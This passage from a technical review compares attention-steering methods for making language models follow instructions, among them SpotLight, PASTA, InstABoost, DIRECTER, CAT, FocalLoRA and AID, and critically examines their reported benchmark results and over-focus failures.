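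Running the softmax twice takes extra time. Venkateswaran and Contractor measured increases of 3 to 33 per cent, depending on the model and the test. In Kang and Kim's separate implementation, SpotLight ran at less than half the model's normal speed. SpotLight also uses more memory, because it prevents some of the usual optimisations.

### A second implementation finds smaller gains

Kang and Kim seem to have run the only independent test of SpotLight so far. The original code was not public, so they rebuilt the method from the paper. They first used a target of 0.3, which they took to be the recommended setting. An early version of the SpotLight paper used 0.3 in its main example and considered targets from 0.1 to 0.4. After trying different targets on IFEval, Kang and Kim settled on 0.1, which the published version also uses.

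The table shows the paper's results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last two columns come from maths problems that required a JSON answer, with the format instruction marked and the problem unmarked.

| | IFEval, all instructions followed (%) | Maths, correct format (%) | Maths, correct solution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 73.5 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Asterisks around the instructions | 75.3 | 83.1 | 82.9 |
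| Worked examples | 74.8 | 98.9 | 87.1 |
| PASTA, usual strength | 66.7 | 99.2 | 48.1 |
| PASTA, weaker | 76.5 | 98.9 | 62.7 |
| SpotLight, target 0.3 | 59.7 | 98.8 | 38.0 |
| SpotLight, target 0.1 | 76.3 | 95.4 | 78.7 |

At a target of 0.3, SpotLight caused severe misprioritisation. Almost every answer had the correct format, but the model solved fewer than half as many problems as before. The loss was larger than PASTA's, even though SpotLight takes much less attention from the unmarked text in any one head. This may be because SpotLight can change all 1,024 heads, while PASTA changed only 50 in this test, so small losses in every layer could add up.

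The lower target reduced correct solutions much less, by 4.0 points, while raising format accuracy by 16.2 points. A weakened version of PASTA scored almost the same as SpotLight on IFEval but still lost 20 points on correct solutions. SpotLight's advantage over PASTA in this comparison is therefore that it harms the task less. Adding worked examples to the prompt worked better than either method on the maths problems.

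Kang and Kim also asked GPT-4o mini to judge whether each answer completed its task, ignoring the formatting rules. The success rate was 84.8 per cent with the plain prompt, 85.7 per cent with SpotLight at the lower target, and 87.6 per cent with asterisks around the instructions. By this measure, SpotLight at the lower target did not harm the primary goal, but it had no clear advantage over asterisks.

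The gains on IFEval were also less consistent than in the original study. SpotLight raised the score of Qwen2.5 7B from 72.4 to 74.9, barely changed that of Qwen2.5 14B, and slightly lowered the scores of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 1B. In the original study, Qwen2.5 3B had gained 11 points, more than any other model.

Different starting points may explain some of this, because a model that starts lower has more room to improve. With the plain prompt, Llama 3.1 8B followed every instruction in 42 per cent of prompts in the original study and 73.5 per cent in Kang and Kim's. Scoring can't account for the gap, since the original study used the more lenient standard. Rewriting the prompts is also unlikely to explain it on its own, because Kang and Kim's rewriting lowered the score by less than one point. The two groups may have formatted the prompts differently or set different limits on answer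 length.

Kang and Kim's models also date from 2024, and there seem to be no published results for SpotLight on anything newer.

### Marking the goal without the detail

SpotLight gives every token in the marked span the same bias, so the order of those tokens' attention weights within a head doesn't change. Venkateswaran and Contractor consider this an advantage because it preserves how the model ranks the instructions by relevance, but if that ranking is wrong, SpotLight preserves the error too.

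Suppose the goal has an attention share of 0.01 and a secondary detail has 0.03. If the user marks both, their combined share is 0.04, as in the earlier example. SpotLight multiplies both shares by $2.5/1.06 \approx 2.36$, so the detail still has three times as much attention as the goal. If the user marks only the goal, SpotLight multiplies its part of the softmax by 10, from 0.01 to 0.10, and the total becomes 1.09. After dividing by this total, the goal has a share of $0.10/1.09 \approx 0.092$ and the detail has $0.03/1.09 \approx 0.028$.

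| Marked text | Share of the goal | Share of the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Goal and detail | 0.024 | 0.071 |
| Goal only | 0.092 | 0.028 |
| Detail only | 0.009 | 0.093 |

The tenant should therefore mark "summarise this lease" but not "in a friendly tone". The tone instruction would lose only about 8 per cent of its weight, so the model could still follow it.

Marking the goal alone doesn't always put it ahead. When SpotLight boosts the goal, the ratio between the two shares becomes

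$$\frac{\text{new share of the goal}}{\text{new share of the detail}} = \frac{\psi_{\text{target}}}{\psi_{\text{detail}}},$$

where $\psi_{\text{detail}}$ is the detail's original share. The goal gets more attention only if the target is higher than that share. A detail that began with 0.15 would still lead by 0.138 to 0.092 at a target of 0.10. The developer could raise the target to 0.3, but that was the setting at which Llama 3.1 8B lost more than half of its correct solutions. SpotLight has no upper limit that would hold the detail down instead.

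It can also be hard to mark the goal and a secondary detail separately. In one ComplexBench prompt, the user is a swimmer who has won a title after a series of injuries. The marked list begins by asking for an acceptance speech of no more than 400 characters, so the goal and a length limit are in the same sentence. With SpotLight, Llama 3.1 8B thanked the coach and teammates, which it had failed to do with the plain prompt, but both speeches were about 600 characters long.

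The landlord has a similar problem, because the 200-word limit is part of the goal and belongs in the marked text. If the model gives the limit too little attention compared with the word "summarise", marking both won't correct that. Setting a separate attention target for each phrase could correct it, but the published experiments use one target for all the marked text.

The order is fixed only within each head, so it can change in the average over several heads. Suppose one head gives the goal 0.01 and the detail 0.03, while another gives them 0.004 and 0.001. On average, the detail gets about twice as much attention as the goal. If the user marks both, SpotLight boosts the second head much more because its combined share is lower. The average becomes 0.048 for the goal and 0.045 for the detail. Marking both could therefore help in some prompts, but the user can't tell which ones without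 looking inside the model.

Neither study tested the advice to mark only the goal. For IFEval, both groups marked the list of instructions and left the task unmarked, the opposite of what the tenant needs. Kang and Kim's maths problems would suit such a test because Kang and Kim score the solution and the format separately. Researchers could mark the problem in one run and the format instruction in another, with the same target, and see whether marking the problem preserves more correct solutions without losing the format.

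## Boosting by a constant, and what happens when the boost is too strong

SpotLight adds a larger bias where the marked text has less attention. Guardieiro and colleagues drop the target and add the same bias everywhere. Their method, Instruction Attention Boosting or InstABoost, raises the attention scores of the instruction's tokens by one constant in every head of every layer:

$$S'_{ij} = \begin{cases} S_{ij} + B & \text{if } j \text{ is in the instruction} \\ S_{ij} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

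Guardieiro and colleagues describe the strength of the boost by the multiplier $M = e^B$ and try values of $M$ up to 20, which corresponds to a bias $B$ of about 3. GUIDE uses essentially the same operation, and its recommended bias of 2 for instructions gives an $M$ of about 7.4. Guardieiro and colleagues add a theory of when boosting helps and when it does harm, and they test their method against PASTA and SpotLight but not GUIDE.

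A constant boost changes different heads than a target does. The table shows the instruction's new share of attention in heads where its initial share is very small, small, moderate or large.

| Share before | SpotLight, target 0.4 | InstABoost, $M = 5$ | InstABoost, $M = 19$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.286 | 0.005 | 0.019 |
| 0.01 | 0.288 | 0.048 | 0.161 |
| 0.1 | 0.308 | 0.357 | 0.679 |
| 0.3 | 0.364 | 0.682 | 0.891 |

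SpotLight brings the instruction to roughly the same share of attention in every head, including heads where it had received almost none. Some of those heads may be attending to the user's question. InstABoost hardly changes those heads even at high strength, but in a head that already attended to the instruction, it can leave little attention for anything else.

### Instructions and context as competing rules

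The theory builds on Logicbreaks, a simplified model of a transformer that two of the researchers had helped develop. The model keeps a list of facts that are true, and the prompt supplies rules of the form "if these facts hold, add that one". The model divides its attention equally among the rules whose conditions are on the list. The layer then sums their contributions and adds a new fact to the list if that fact's total reaches two thirds.

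Some of the rules come from the instruction. All the others, whether they come from the user's question, from a document or from earlier steps, count as competing rules. If $m$ instruction rules and $k$ competing rules apply, each gets a weight of $1/(m+k)$. After a boost, each instruction rule counts $M$ times as much as a competing rule, and the weight of a competing rule falls to $1/(mM+k)$. To have the same effect as before, a competing rule has to push harder by the *inflation factor*,

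$$\text{Infl}(B) = \frac{m e^B + k}{m + k}.$$

With one instruction rule, three competing rules and a fivefold boost (a bias of about 1.6), the weight of each competing rule falls from 1/4 to 1/8. The inflation factor is $(5+3)/(1+3) = 2$, so the minimum force needed to override the instruction doubles. In the proofs, this factor applies when the context erases a true fact or forces in an unsupported one. The bound takes a different form when the context cancels an instruction rule directly.

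These results rest on strong assumptions. All the rules that apply must start with the same score, and all the others must score lower by a gap larger than the boost. Each instruction must also break down into simple if-then rules. "Sound sad" might qualify as such a rule, but "write a fair summary of this lease" seems harder to express this way. The inflation factor therefore shows the direction of a boost's effect and what weakens it, but it doesn't predict how a real model will behave.

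A constant boost weakens as the text gets longer. The competing rules include a record of every earlier step, so $k$ keeps growing as the model works. With one instruction rule and 99 competing rules, a fivefold boost gives a factor of only $(5+99)/100 = 1.04$. If real models behave similarly, the effect of a constant boost should fade over a long conversation, a situation that SpotLight's target handles well. Guardieiro and colleagues tested InstABoost on single questions, where the fading would hardly show.

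They also tested the theory on a model trained to do simple logical inference. They added text designed to make it forget a fact or skip a rule, and repeated that text until it worked. They needed more repetitions when the bias was larger. Without this text, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.6 per cent with no bias to 99.3 per cent with a bias of 2.5. These results support the theory in the setting it describes, where every rule is explicit.

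### When the boost silences the context

The competing rules also include ones the answer needs, such as a question about art or the clauses of a lease. The boost reduces the weight of every competing rule by the same factor, so when it protects against hostile rules, it weakens helpful context just as much.

In the same example, too strong a boost keeps a new fact off the list. The theory multiplies each weight by a fixed scale. With a scale of 4, a single competing rule contributes $4 \times 1/4 = 1$ before the boost, well above the two thirds that a new fact needs. After a fivefold boost, it contributes only $4 \times 1/8 = 0.5$. A threefold boost would barely keep the fact on the list, since $4/(3+3) = 2/3$, but the inflation factor would then be 1.5 instead of 2.

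Guardieiro and colleagues prove similarly that with SpotLight, a high enough target share keeps useful context from adding facts. They use this result to explain why SpotLight harms relevance more than InstABoost does. But in the example, the context stops contributing once the instruction's share passes 0.5, and a constant boost with $M = 3$ also brings the share to exactly 0.5. On this theory, the damage depends on the instruction's final share, whichever method produced it.

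The proof also assumes that SpotLight reaches its target, but SpotLight always falls short when it has to intervene. Starting from a share of 0.25, the target would have to be above 0.75 to suppress the context in this example, while the proof puts the limit at 0.5. The difference between heads in the first table seems a better explanation. If a method leaves some of a real model's many heads almost unchanged, the question may still influence the output where a uniform target would prevent it. Guardieiro and colleagues similarly argue that a constant boost needs no selection of heads, because it changes little where the instruction already had little attention.

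### A sad answer that doesn't define art

The clearest case of over-focus comes from their tests on emotion. Before each question, they told Llama 3 8B to respond as if it were feeling sad and to express the emotion clearly. One question was "How do you define art?"

With SpotLight at a target of 0.2, the model's answer included many sighs and described art as a reflection of the human experience. At a target of 0.4, the model wrote only that it was feeling "a deep sense of sadness" as it responded to the question, and never mentioned art. With InstABoost at $M = 19$, the model still described art as a way to express deep and painful feelings.

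The question is the main goal here, and the sadness is a secondary detail. A definition in an ordinary voice would still be of some use to the person who asked, while a sad reply with no definition would be useless. Since the weaker setting produced a definition and the stronger one did not, the extra attention caused the failure, even though the method is meant to make models follow their prompts more closely.

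The marked text included the words "Respond to the following question", and the reply repeated them almost exactly. As in PASTA's JSON task, marking a reference to the goal did not protect the text the model needed, which was outside the marked span.

The example doesn't explain the failed maths answers in which Qi and colleagues found higher attention to constraints, because nobody had boosted anything there.

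Methods other than SpotLight can also over-focus. In another example, the researchers asked the model to name the world's longest river, again in a sad voice. It named the Nile with the instruction alone and with PASTA. With SpotLight, it wrote mostly sighs and tears and gave no name. With InstABoost, it called the river "a reminder of all the things that have been lost" and had not named it by the time the published text cuts off.

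To measure this more widely, the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash rate the relevance of each answer from 0 to 2. As they increased the strength, relevance fell steeply with SpotLight and only gradually with InstABoost, both for sadness and for a task in which the model had to sound as if it wanted power. However, they told Gemini to ignore correctness, so a sad reply that named the Thames as the world's longest river would still get a 2.

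The strengths are also hard to compare. The researchers rescaled multipliers from 3 to 19 to line up with SpotLight targets from 0.1 to 0.9, but there is no reason to think a multiplier of 9 is as strong as a target of 0.4. A developer would want to know which method keeps answers more relevant when both make the model sound equally sad. At a target of 0.2, SpotLight's answer about art had the top relevance score too.

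### The comparison on Llama 3 8B

For the main comparison, Guardieiro and colleagues chose settings on one set of examples and tested them on another. In the persona tasks, they told the model to answer as if it were seeking power or wealth. The emotion tasks used 50 questions for each of six emotions. In the question-answering tasks, they asked the model for correct facts, and in the toxicity task, they asked it to complete an offensive sentence respectfully. The table gives the percentage of answers that counted as successes.

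| | Persona | Emotion | Question answering | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 16.0 | 4.3 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
| Instruction alone | 86.0 | 69.3 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| PASTA | 88.5 | 82.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| SpotLight | 79.0 | 92.7 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| InstABoost | 92.5 | 88.0 | 62.5 | 62.0 |

Most of the effect comes from the instruction in the prompt. InstABoost's clearest gain over the instruction alone is on emotion, at almost 19 points, and much of that comes from fear, joy and sadness. With the instruction alone, the model already expressed disgust and surprise nearly every time. SpotLight does better than InstABoost on emotion, and InstABoost does best on the persona tasks.

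The paper states that InstABoost consistently outperforms the instruction alone, "never harming its performance". On toxicity, however, it scores 2 points lower, and on a second model, Gemma 7B, 5 points lower (54 against 59 per cent). The margins of error are about 10 points, so these results don't show that InstABoost does harm. Nor do they show that PASTA and SpotLight do harm, although both scored 6 points below the instruction alone on Llama. The differences in question answering are also within the margins of error.

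*Instruction Following by Principled Attention Boosting of Large Language Models*, the version revised for the machine-learning conference ICLR, claims in its abstract that InstABoost matches or outperforms all the methods it was compared with. The results for Gemma 7B don't fully support this. When the model had to seek power in free-form answers, it succeeded 34 per cent of the time with InstABoost and 58 per cent with PASTA. When it had to seek wealth, it succeeded 84 per cent of the time with InstABoost and 34 per cent with PASTA. Results that differ this much between two similar tasks are a weak basis for ranking the methods.

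More importantly for misprioritisation, most of these scores measure only the secondary detail. In the emotion tasks, a separate classifier checks whether the text expresses the right feeling, so the reply that ignored art could count as a success. The toxicity task has a similar problem, because a polite refusal can lower the toxicity score just as a respectful ending can. In one published example, the model refused to finish the sentence both with the instruction alone and with InstABoost.

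Question answering does measure the primary goal, and InstABoost left accuracy unchanged. However, the boosted instruction only asked for a correct answer, with no tone or persona to distract the model from it. The result is mildly reassuring because boosting the goal did no visible damage, but it doesn't show whether boosting a goal helps when a detail competes with it.

The way the researchers chose settings may have made over-focus more likely. They picked the strength with the highest success rate among those with an average fluency score of at least 1 out of 2, and did not consider relevance. For SpotLight on sadness, the chosen setting had a fluency of 1.04, just above the minimum, compared with 1.48 for InstABoost and 1.82 for the instruction alone. A developer who also required relevant answers might have chosen a lower target for SpotLight, which would have made its effect milder.

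SpotLight's targets in this comparison went up to 0.3, so the art example, at 0.4, used a stronger setting than any of the results in the table. The researchers tuned PASTA less, keeping its original strength. In Kang and Kim's tests, a weaker PASTA did much better than the original. Guardieiro and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, and there seems to be no independent test of InstABoost against these methods. They acknowledge that their instructions were short and simple, and that longer or more abstract ones might not work as well.

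### Too much strength in other methods

Other experiments also find that a stronger boost eventually stops helping. *AI Steerability 360* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for comparing steering methods, tested PASTA at increasing strengths on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Beyond a certain strength, the model gave worse answers and also followed the marked instructions less well. A developer who tracks only compliance would notice this problem. The art example is more troublesome because compliance stayed high.

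Guardieiro and colleagues found that adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state too strongly made the text break down into repetition, whereas raising attention kept the text readable but could make it drift away from the question. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) suggests that the difference between the methods is less clear, because adding vectors also made models lose track of the user's prompt and turn entirely to the behaviour the vector encouraged. The text was also less coherent, scoring 49.3 compared with about 88 for ordinary prompting.

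An answer can also look compliant and still show over-focus. Balp-Straffon and colleagues pushed a model's internal state towards obeying the developer's instruction over the user's. At a high strength, the push distorted what one answer said, but the answer still passed the automatic check on verb tense. A program that checks only the tense would record this as an improvement.

### Changing the boost as the model writes

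A constant boost applies equally to every request and every word of the reply. *The Safety Operator* (2026) criticises PASTA, SEKA and InstABoost for this, because they can only strengthen an instruction, not weaken it when it doesn't fit. It instead trains the prompt's tokens in advance, so that a safety instruction has a strong effect on harmful requests and almost none on harmless ones. The InstABoost formula does allow a negative bias, but someone would have to decide when to use it.

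In some settings, software can decide what to boost. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) applies InstABoost's added bias to a model that steers a car. The bias changes from frame to frame and applies to the part of the image where a detector finds a particular vehicle. A chat assistant has no comparable detector for the primary goal of a request.

Kang and Kim try to limit the damage instead. Their method, DIRECTER, multiplies the keys of the marked tokens by 100, which is a very strong boost, but it checks the result before the model writes each word. The model first calculates its next word without the boost and then with it. DIRECTER accepts the boosted choice only if

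$$p(\text{boosted choice}) \ge 0.5 \times p(\text{usual choice}),$$

where both probabilities come from the model without the boost. If the choice fails this test, DIRECTER boosts only half as many layers and tries again. It starts with all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and if even a single boosted layer gives an implausible word, the model writes its usual one.

Suppose the model is about to answer the question about art. Without a boost, its most likely first word is "Art", with a probability of 0.40. With the boost, the most likely first word is "Sadly". If "Sadly" had a probability of 0.25 without the boost, DIRECTER accepts it, because the limit is 0.20. If it had only 0.05, DIRECTER weakens the boost. The reply can become sadder where a sad word was already plausible, while the question still influences the rest.

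DIRECTER improved both scores on the maths problems with a required JSON format, to 99.1 per cent for format and 86.9 per cent for solutions, whereas SpotLight and PASTA had made the model solve fewer problems correctly. When Kang and Kim removed the check and kept the strength fixed, boosting one or two layers slightly improved results on general instructions, but boosting many layers caused a steep decline.

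They also added the check to PASTA and SpotLight. One prompt told the model to repeat a request for a blog post about public transport and then write the post. With PASTA alone, the model's whole reply was "First repeat the sentence above word for word without change." With the check added, the model repeated the request and began the post.

DIRECTER's advantage is smaller in some comparisons. Worked examples in the prompt did about as well on the maths problems. The share of answers that completed their main task rose from 84.8 to 91.7 per cent when GPT-4o mini judged them, but only from 84.0 to 85.9 per cent when ten people rated the answers to 50 of the prompts. Boosting randomly chosen words of the prompt gave about 40 per cent of the gain on IFEval, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on marking the right text. Kang and Kim did not test InstABoost.

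The check can block a boost meant to restore a lost goal, because it judges which words are plausible by the probabilities the model gives them without the boost. In the car wash question, the six open models that failed made "walk" at least nine times as likely as "drive" on average when asked for a one-word verdict. DIRECTER requires the new word to be at least half as likely as the old one, so it would usually reject "drive" at that point even if a boost to "I want to wash my car" made the model prefer it. Letting the model reason first might make "drive" plausible enough to pass, but nobody seems to have tried this.

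## Constraining attention by training and by masking

Training can change the probabilities that DIRECTER relies on, and it removes the need to mark words each time the model runs. Causal Attention Tuning (CAT) trains a model to give at least a minimum amount of attention to the words that determine an answer. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025) developed it for models that rely on misleading patterns in their training data.

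### Labelling the words that determine an answer

The researchers begin by writing a few examples for each kind of task. In one, William has 2 bottle caps and buys 41 more, and the answer, 43, is linked to "2 bottle caps" and "41 more". An assistant model then reads the examples together with a training question and its correct answer, and lists the earlier words that each important word depends on. Software converts these lists into pairs of tokens. With the assistant model the researchers recommend, this costs about $0.14 per million tokens of training text, compared with about $18 for GPT-4o.

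During training, the software averages the attention weights over every head and layer. For each token $i$ with labelled causes, it calculates $C_i$, the average weight on the causal tokens, and $N_i$, the average weight on all the other tokens so far. The extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} = \sum_i \max\left(0,\ \alpha - \frac{C_i}{N_i}\right).$$

The attention loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}$ is zero if the causal tokens get at least $\alpha$ times the average weight of the others, and otherwise grows with the shortfall. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}$ is the usual next-token prediction loss. The factor $\gamma$ shrinks by about 63 per cent with each pass through the data, so the constraint has most of its influence early in training.

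Suppose the model is about to write "43" and can draw on 20 tokens. The first is an attention sink with a weight of 0.81, and the other 19 have 0.01 each, including the two causal tokens, "2" and "41". Then

$$C = 0.01, \qquad N = \frac{0.98}{18} \approx 0.054, \qquad \frac{C}{N} \approx 0.18 .$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, this row adds about 0.12 to the loss. To avoid the penalty, each causal token needs a weight of about 0.016. If the extra weight comes from the sink, the causal tokens get 1.6 times as much attention as an ordinary word.

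Han and colleagues mostly set $\alpha$ between 0.05 and 0.35, so the causal tokens can receive less attention than the average of the others without a penalty. In the example, such a low setting can still have an effect because the sink inflates the average. If the other 18 tokens shared their attention evenly, the same minimum of 0.016 would be less than a third of an ordinary word's weight.

The minimum also depends on the length of the text. In the example, the two causal tokens need a combined share of attention of about 3.2 per cent. In a 200-token text, they would need only 0.3 per cent. SpotLight's target, by contrast, stays the same regardless of prompt length.

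Because CAT averages over the whole model, a few heads can satisfy the constraint for all the others. There is some evidence that it matters which layers are constrained. *FOCUS* (2026) trains a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, to find an object in a picture from a few examples, and adds an attention loss to this training. The model scored 62.8 with the loss on the first five layers, 57.1 with the loss on the average of all layers, and 42.1 with it on the last five. Those results concern attention to parts of an image, so the best layers for a written instruction could differ.

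### When a misleading pattern stops holding

To test CAT, Han and colleagues built a task in which a model predicts someone's risk of lung cancer from eight numbers. Smoking, weight and exercise determine the risk. In the training data, three other numbers follow them exactly, apart from rounding. For example, clothing size always equals weight, and the score for yellow fingers is 1.5 times the score for smoking. A model can therefore do well in training by using clothing size instead of weight. One test keeps these relationships (in distribution), and the other makes the three misleading numbers random (out of distribution).

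The table shows the percentage accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B after ordinary training and after CAT. The harder version has 14 variables and requires a number from 0 to 100 as the answer.

| Training examples | In distribution, ordinary | In distribution, CAT | Out of distribution, ordinary | Out of distribution, CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 90.5 | 94.0 | 86.3 | 89.0 |
| 800 | 93.3 | 93.5 | 64.5 | 90.5 |
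| 1,600 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 88.3 | 89.3 |
| 3,000 (harder version) | 57.8 | 61.4 | 49.6 | 58.5 |

The paper's abstract highlights the rise from 64.5 to 90.5 per cent with 800 examples. But ordinary training reached 86.3 per cent with 400 examples and 88.3 with 1,600, so its 64.5 per cent with 800 looks unusually poor. The researchers used a single random seed throughout, so it is hard to tell how often ordinary training does this badly. With 400 and 1,600 examples, CAT gained only 1 to 3 points out of distribution.

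Across three models and two ways of training them, CAT raised scores by an average of 4.0 points in distribution and 7.6 points out of distribution. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the harder version, from 25.4 to 55.9 per cent out of distribution. CAT also lowered one score, from 93.3 to 90.5 per cent, for the same model in distribution. The researchers tuned $\alpha$ on the easier version, and ordinary training has no such setting, so the extra attempts may account for part of the gain.

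Increasing $\alpha$ raised accuracy up to a point and then lowered it. Han and colleagues suggest that too much attention on the causal words disrupts what the model learned before this training. A minimum level of attention set through training can apparently be too strong, just as a boost to attention at run time can.

On school maths and reasoning questions, CAT beat ordinary training in 32 of 35 comparisons, by an average of 1.6 points. The benefit depended on how much of the model the researchers trained. For one set of maths problems, they reported CAT's average score over six values of $\alpha$, which avoids selecting only the best result. When they trained all the weights of the two smaller models, CAT's averages were about 3 points above ordinary training. When they used LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of added weights, CAT's averages were less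 than half a point above ordinary training in all three models.

These tests measure whether the model achieves the primary goal, which is to give the right prediction or solve the problem. However, clothing size is a distraction in the data, not a secondary detail of the request, so any benefit for misprioritisation is an inference. That inference is reasonable for the car wash question, where distance misleads a model much as clothing size does here. A developer could train a model on many errands and label "wash my car" as a cause of "drive", but the labels could not include the unstated requirement.

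### Tuning the heads that react to a conflict

*Don't Forget the Enjoin* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents FocalLoRA, a method that changes only a few attention heads, whereas CAT changes attention throughout the model. FocalLoRA is for conflicts between a system message and a user's instruction, such as when the system message tells an assistant to answer in French and a user asks for a pasta recipe in English. In such conflicts, the model often attends more to the user's words.

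FocalLoRA first compares the model's attention on ordinary prompts with its attention on prompts that contain a conflict. It combines several measures of the difference into one score per head, and the highest-scoring heads are the *focal heads*. PASTA instead ranks heads by how well the model performs when an engineer steers them.

Shi and colleagues then tune the focal heads with LoRA. According to their conference poster, they train only the weights that produce queries and keys, which control how the heads distribute attention, and leave the value weights unchanged. They also add a loss that shifts attention towards the system message. Developers don't need to mark words at run time because the chat format already identifies the system message.

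The researchers tuned 0.0188 per cent of Llama-8B's parameters, or about 1.5 million out of 8 billion, and report "a 35.52% ↑ in system instruction compliance". Neither the abstract nor the introduction specifies whether this is a relative increase or a gain in percentage points. If compliance started at 40 per cent, a relative increase would bring it to about 54 per cent, and a gain in points to about 76.

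This setting is closer to misprioritisation than CAT's because Shi and colleagues divide each prompt into a system instruction, a user instruction and a user task. In the example, the two language instructions are secondary details and the recipe is the primary goal. But the reported figure measures compliance with the system instruction. It shows which detail the model followed, not how well it did the task, so any benefit to the primary goal is again an inference.

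The main goal usually comes from the user, while a developer's system message often contains rules about tone and length. The model in Jo's interview coaching tool usually failed the car wash question when it had a long system message of this kind. Training a model to attend more to such a message might make that failure more common. FocalLoRA would suit a tool whose system message states the main goal, such as one that must always produce a valid contract.

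### Cutting instruction words off from an image

The methods so far raise attention to chosen words. In *Attention Hijackers*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) instead cut some words of the instruction off from part of the input. They studied hallucination in vision-language models, where a model describes objects that aren't in the picture. In one example, a model described a picture of a skier, a building and a poster, and added a dining table and a chair.

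Chen and colleagues argue that certain instruction tokens, which they call *attention hijackers*, contribute to these errors. A hijacker gathers information from a small, often unhelpful part of the image, and the words of the answer then keep drawing on that part. The researchers attribute up to 46.7 per cent of hallucinations to hijackers, depending on the model. Their method, AID, finds the hijackers while the model runs and needs no training.

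AID's first step estimates how much image information each instruction token passes to the answer. Image tokens start with a value of 1 and instruction tokens with 0, and attention weights determine how much moves between them at each layer. If an instruction token gives two image tokens weights of 0.2 and 0.1, it receives 0.3 in the first layer. An answer token that gives this instruction token a weight of 0.5 then receives 0.15 from it. AID sums these amounts across layers and answer tokens, and selects the two instruction tokens that pass on the most. GUIDE's Influence measure tracks marked text in a similar way, but also accounts for vector lengths, which AID ignores.

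In the second step, AID blocks the two hijackers from attending to the image or to other instruction tokens that carry information from it. The words stay in the prompt, and the model can still use their meaning in its answer.

The third step guards against masking too much. AID compares the image information that reaches the answer through the instruction with what reaches it directly from the image. If masking lowers the ratio of the first to the second, say from 0.6 to 0.4, AID keeps the mask. Otherwise, it restores the connection.

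The table gives the main results for three models that wrote detailed captions. The baseline and AID both use beam search, which keeps several candidate sentences as the model writes.

| | Captions with an invented object (%), baseline | With AID | Real objects mentioned (%), baseline | With AID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 50.0 | 41.8 | 77.8 | 77.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 40.2 | 34.0 | 57.3 | 55.1 |
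| mPLUG-Owl2 | 59.0 | 53.0 | 72.8 | 71.5 |

AID reduced the share of captions with invented objects by 6 to 8 points. All three models also mentioned slightly fewer of the real objects, so a little of the improvement may come from more cautious captions. On MM-Vet, a broader test of tasks such as reading text in images, LLaVA-1.5's total score barely changed, from 31.1 to 31.8.

A control experiment supports the way AID chooses tokens. Masking random instruction tokens in LLaVA-1.5 slightly raised the share of captions with an invented object, from 50.0 to 50.8 per cent, and raised the share of mentioned objects that were invented from 15.4 to 22.5 per cent. Masking one hijacker lowered the share of captions with an invented object to 44.8 per cent, masking two lowered it to 43.0, and masking three lowered it only to 45.6. Adding the third step to the two-token version brought it down to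 41.8. The gain therefore depends on which tokens are masked, and masking too many can reduce it.

The test measures what the user wants, since an accurate caption is the primary goal. But the prompt was "Please describe this image in detail", and the researchers didn't check whether the hijackers came from the goal or from a secondary detail such as "in detail". The idea that masking would help with misprioritisation is an inference here too.

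The effect of such a mask on text would also depend on the order of the prompt. If the tenant pastes the lease first and then asks for a friendly summary, the word "friendly" can carry information from the lease to the answer, and a mask could block that route. If the request comes before the lease, "friendly" can't attend to the lease, so the mask would change nothing. In either case, the answer could still attend too much to "friendly" directly, because AID doesn't limit that attention.

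### Attention in robots that learn to follow instructions

The three methods above are based on the assumption that changing a model's attention will improve its performance. *Beyond Linear Decodability* offers a check on this assumption by measuring attention before and after robot models learn to follow instructions. The models predict how a scene will change and how the robot should move, but they often ignore the instruction and repeat a task from their training. On one benchmark, OpenWAM followed the instruction in 5.1 per cent of trials and carried out the original training task in 80.9 per cent.

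The researchers compared two kinds of training, neither of which constrained attention. In the first, the model saw demonstrations that began with the same scene but came with different instructions, such as lifting the white shoe or the brown one. The second added a loss that required the model's internal state to show which part of the picture contained the instructed object. It raised OpenWAM's success on the benchmark from 5.1 to 65.1 per cent.

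The model divides its main camera image into 80 patches, and each patch gives attention to the words of the instruction. The researchers measured the share that fell on *distinctive words*, meaning words that appear in one instruction for a scene but not in the others, such as "white" and "brown". They also measured whether this attention came from the right part of the image:

$$S = \log \frac{q_{\text{target}}}{q_{\text{other}}},$$

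where $q_{\text{target}}$ is the average attention that patches showing the instructed object give to the distinctive words, and $q_{\text{other}}$ is the same for the other candidate objects. They averaged $S$ over all layers. A value of 0 means no difference, and a value of 0.239 means about 27 per cent more attention from the instructed object, since $e^{0.239} \approx 1.27$.

| Training | Change in attention to distinctive words | $S$ before | $S$ after |
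|---|---|---|---|
| Paired demonstrations, 10,000 steps | No clear change | 0.011 | 0.071 |
| Paired demonstrations, 50,000 steps on a larger set | 21% lower | 0.011 | 0.052 |
| Loss for locating the object | 17% higher | 0.028 | 0.239 |

Better instruction following therefore did not require more attention to the distinctive words, which received less after the longest training. The difference between the right object and the others did increase each time, although it remained small after the paired demonstrations.

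Neither measure predicted which instructions the robot would carry out. The researchers compared attention with success for 24 instructions, each tried 20 times before the 10,000 training steps and 20 times after. The correlation between success and total attention to the distinctive words was −0.01 (95 per cent interval −0.25 to 0.21). For $S$ in the layers they examined, it was −0.02, with a similarly wide interval. A modest relationship in either direction is still possible, and averaging over heads could hide a strong effect in a few of them.

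An intervention on the model's internal state had a much clearer effect. The researchers ran the model on the same image with two instructions and compared its state at each object. They took half the difference between the two comparisons as the signal that the instruction adds to the object it names. Adding 32 times this signal at the instructed object raised success on a set of picking tasks from 3.8 to 53.0 per cent, with no training. Information about the right object was already reaching the image patches, but the signal was too weak to override the learned habit. The loss for locating the object seems to work similarly. In one layer, it raised the length of the signal from 3.4 to 14.1, while the part of the state associated with the habit fell only from 26.1 to 22.9.

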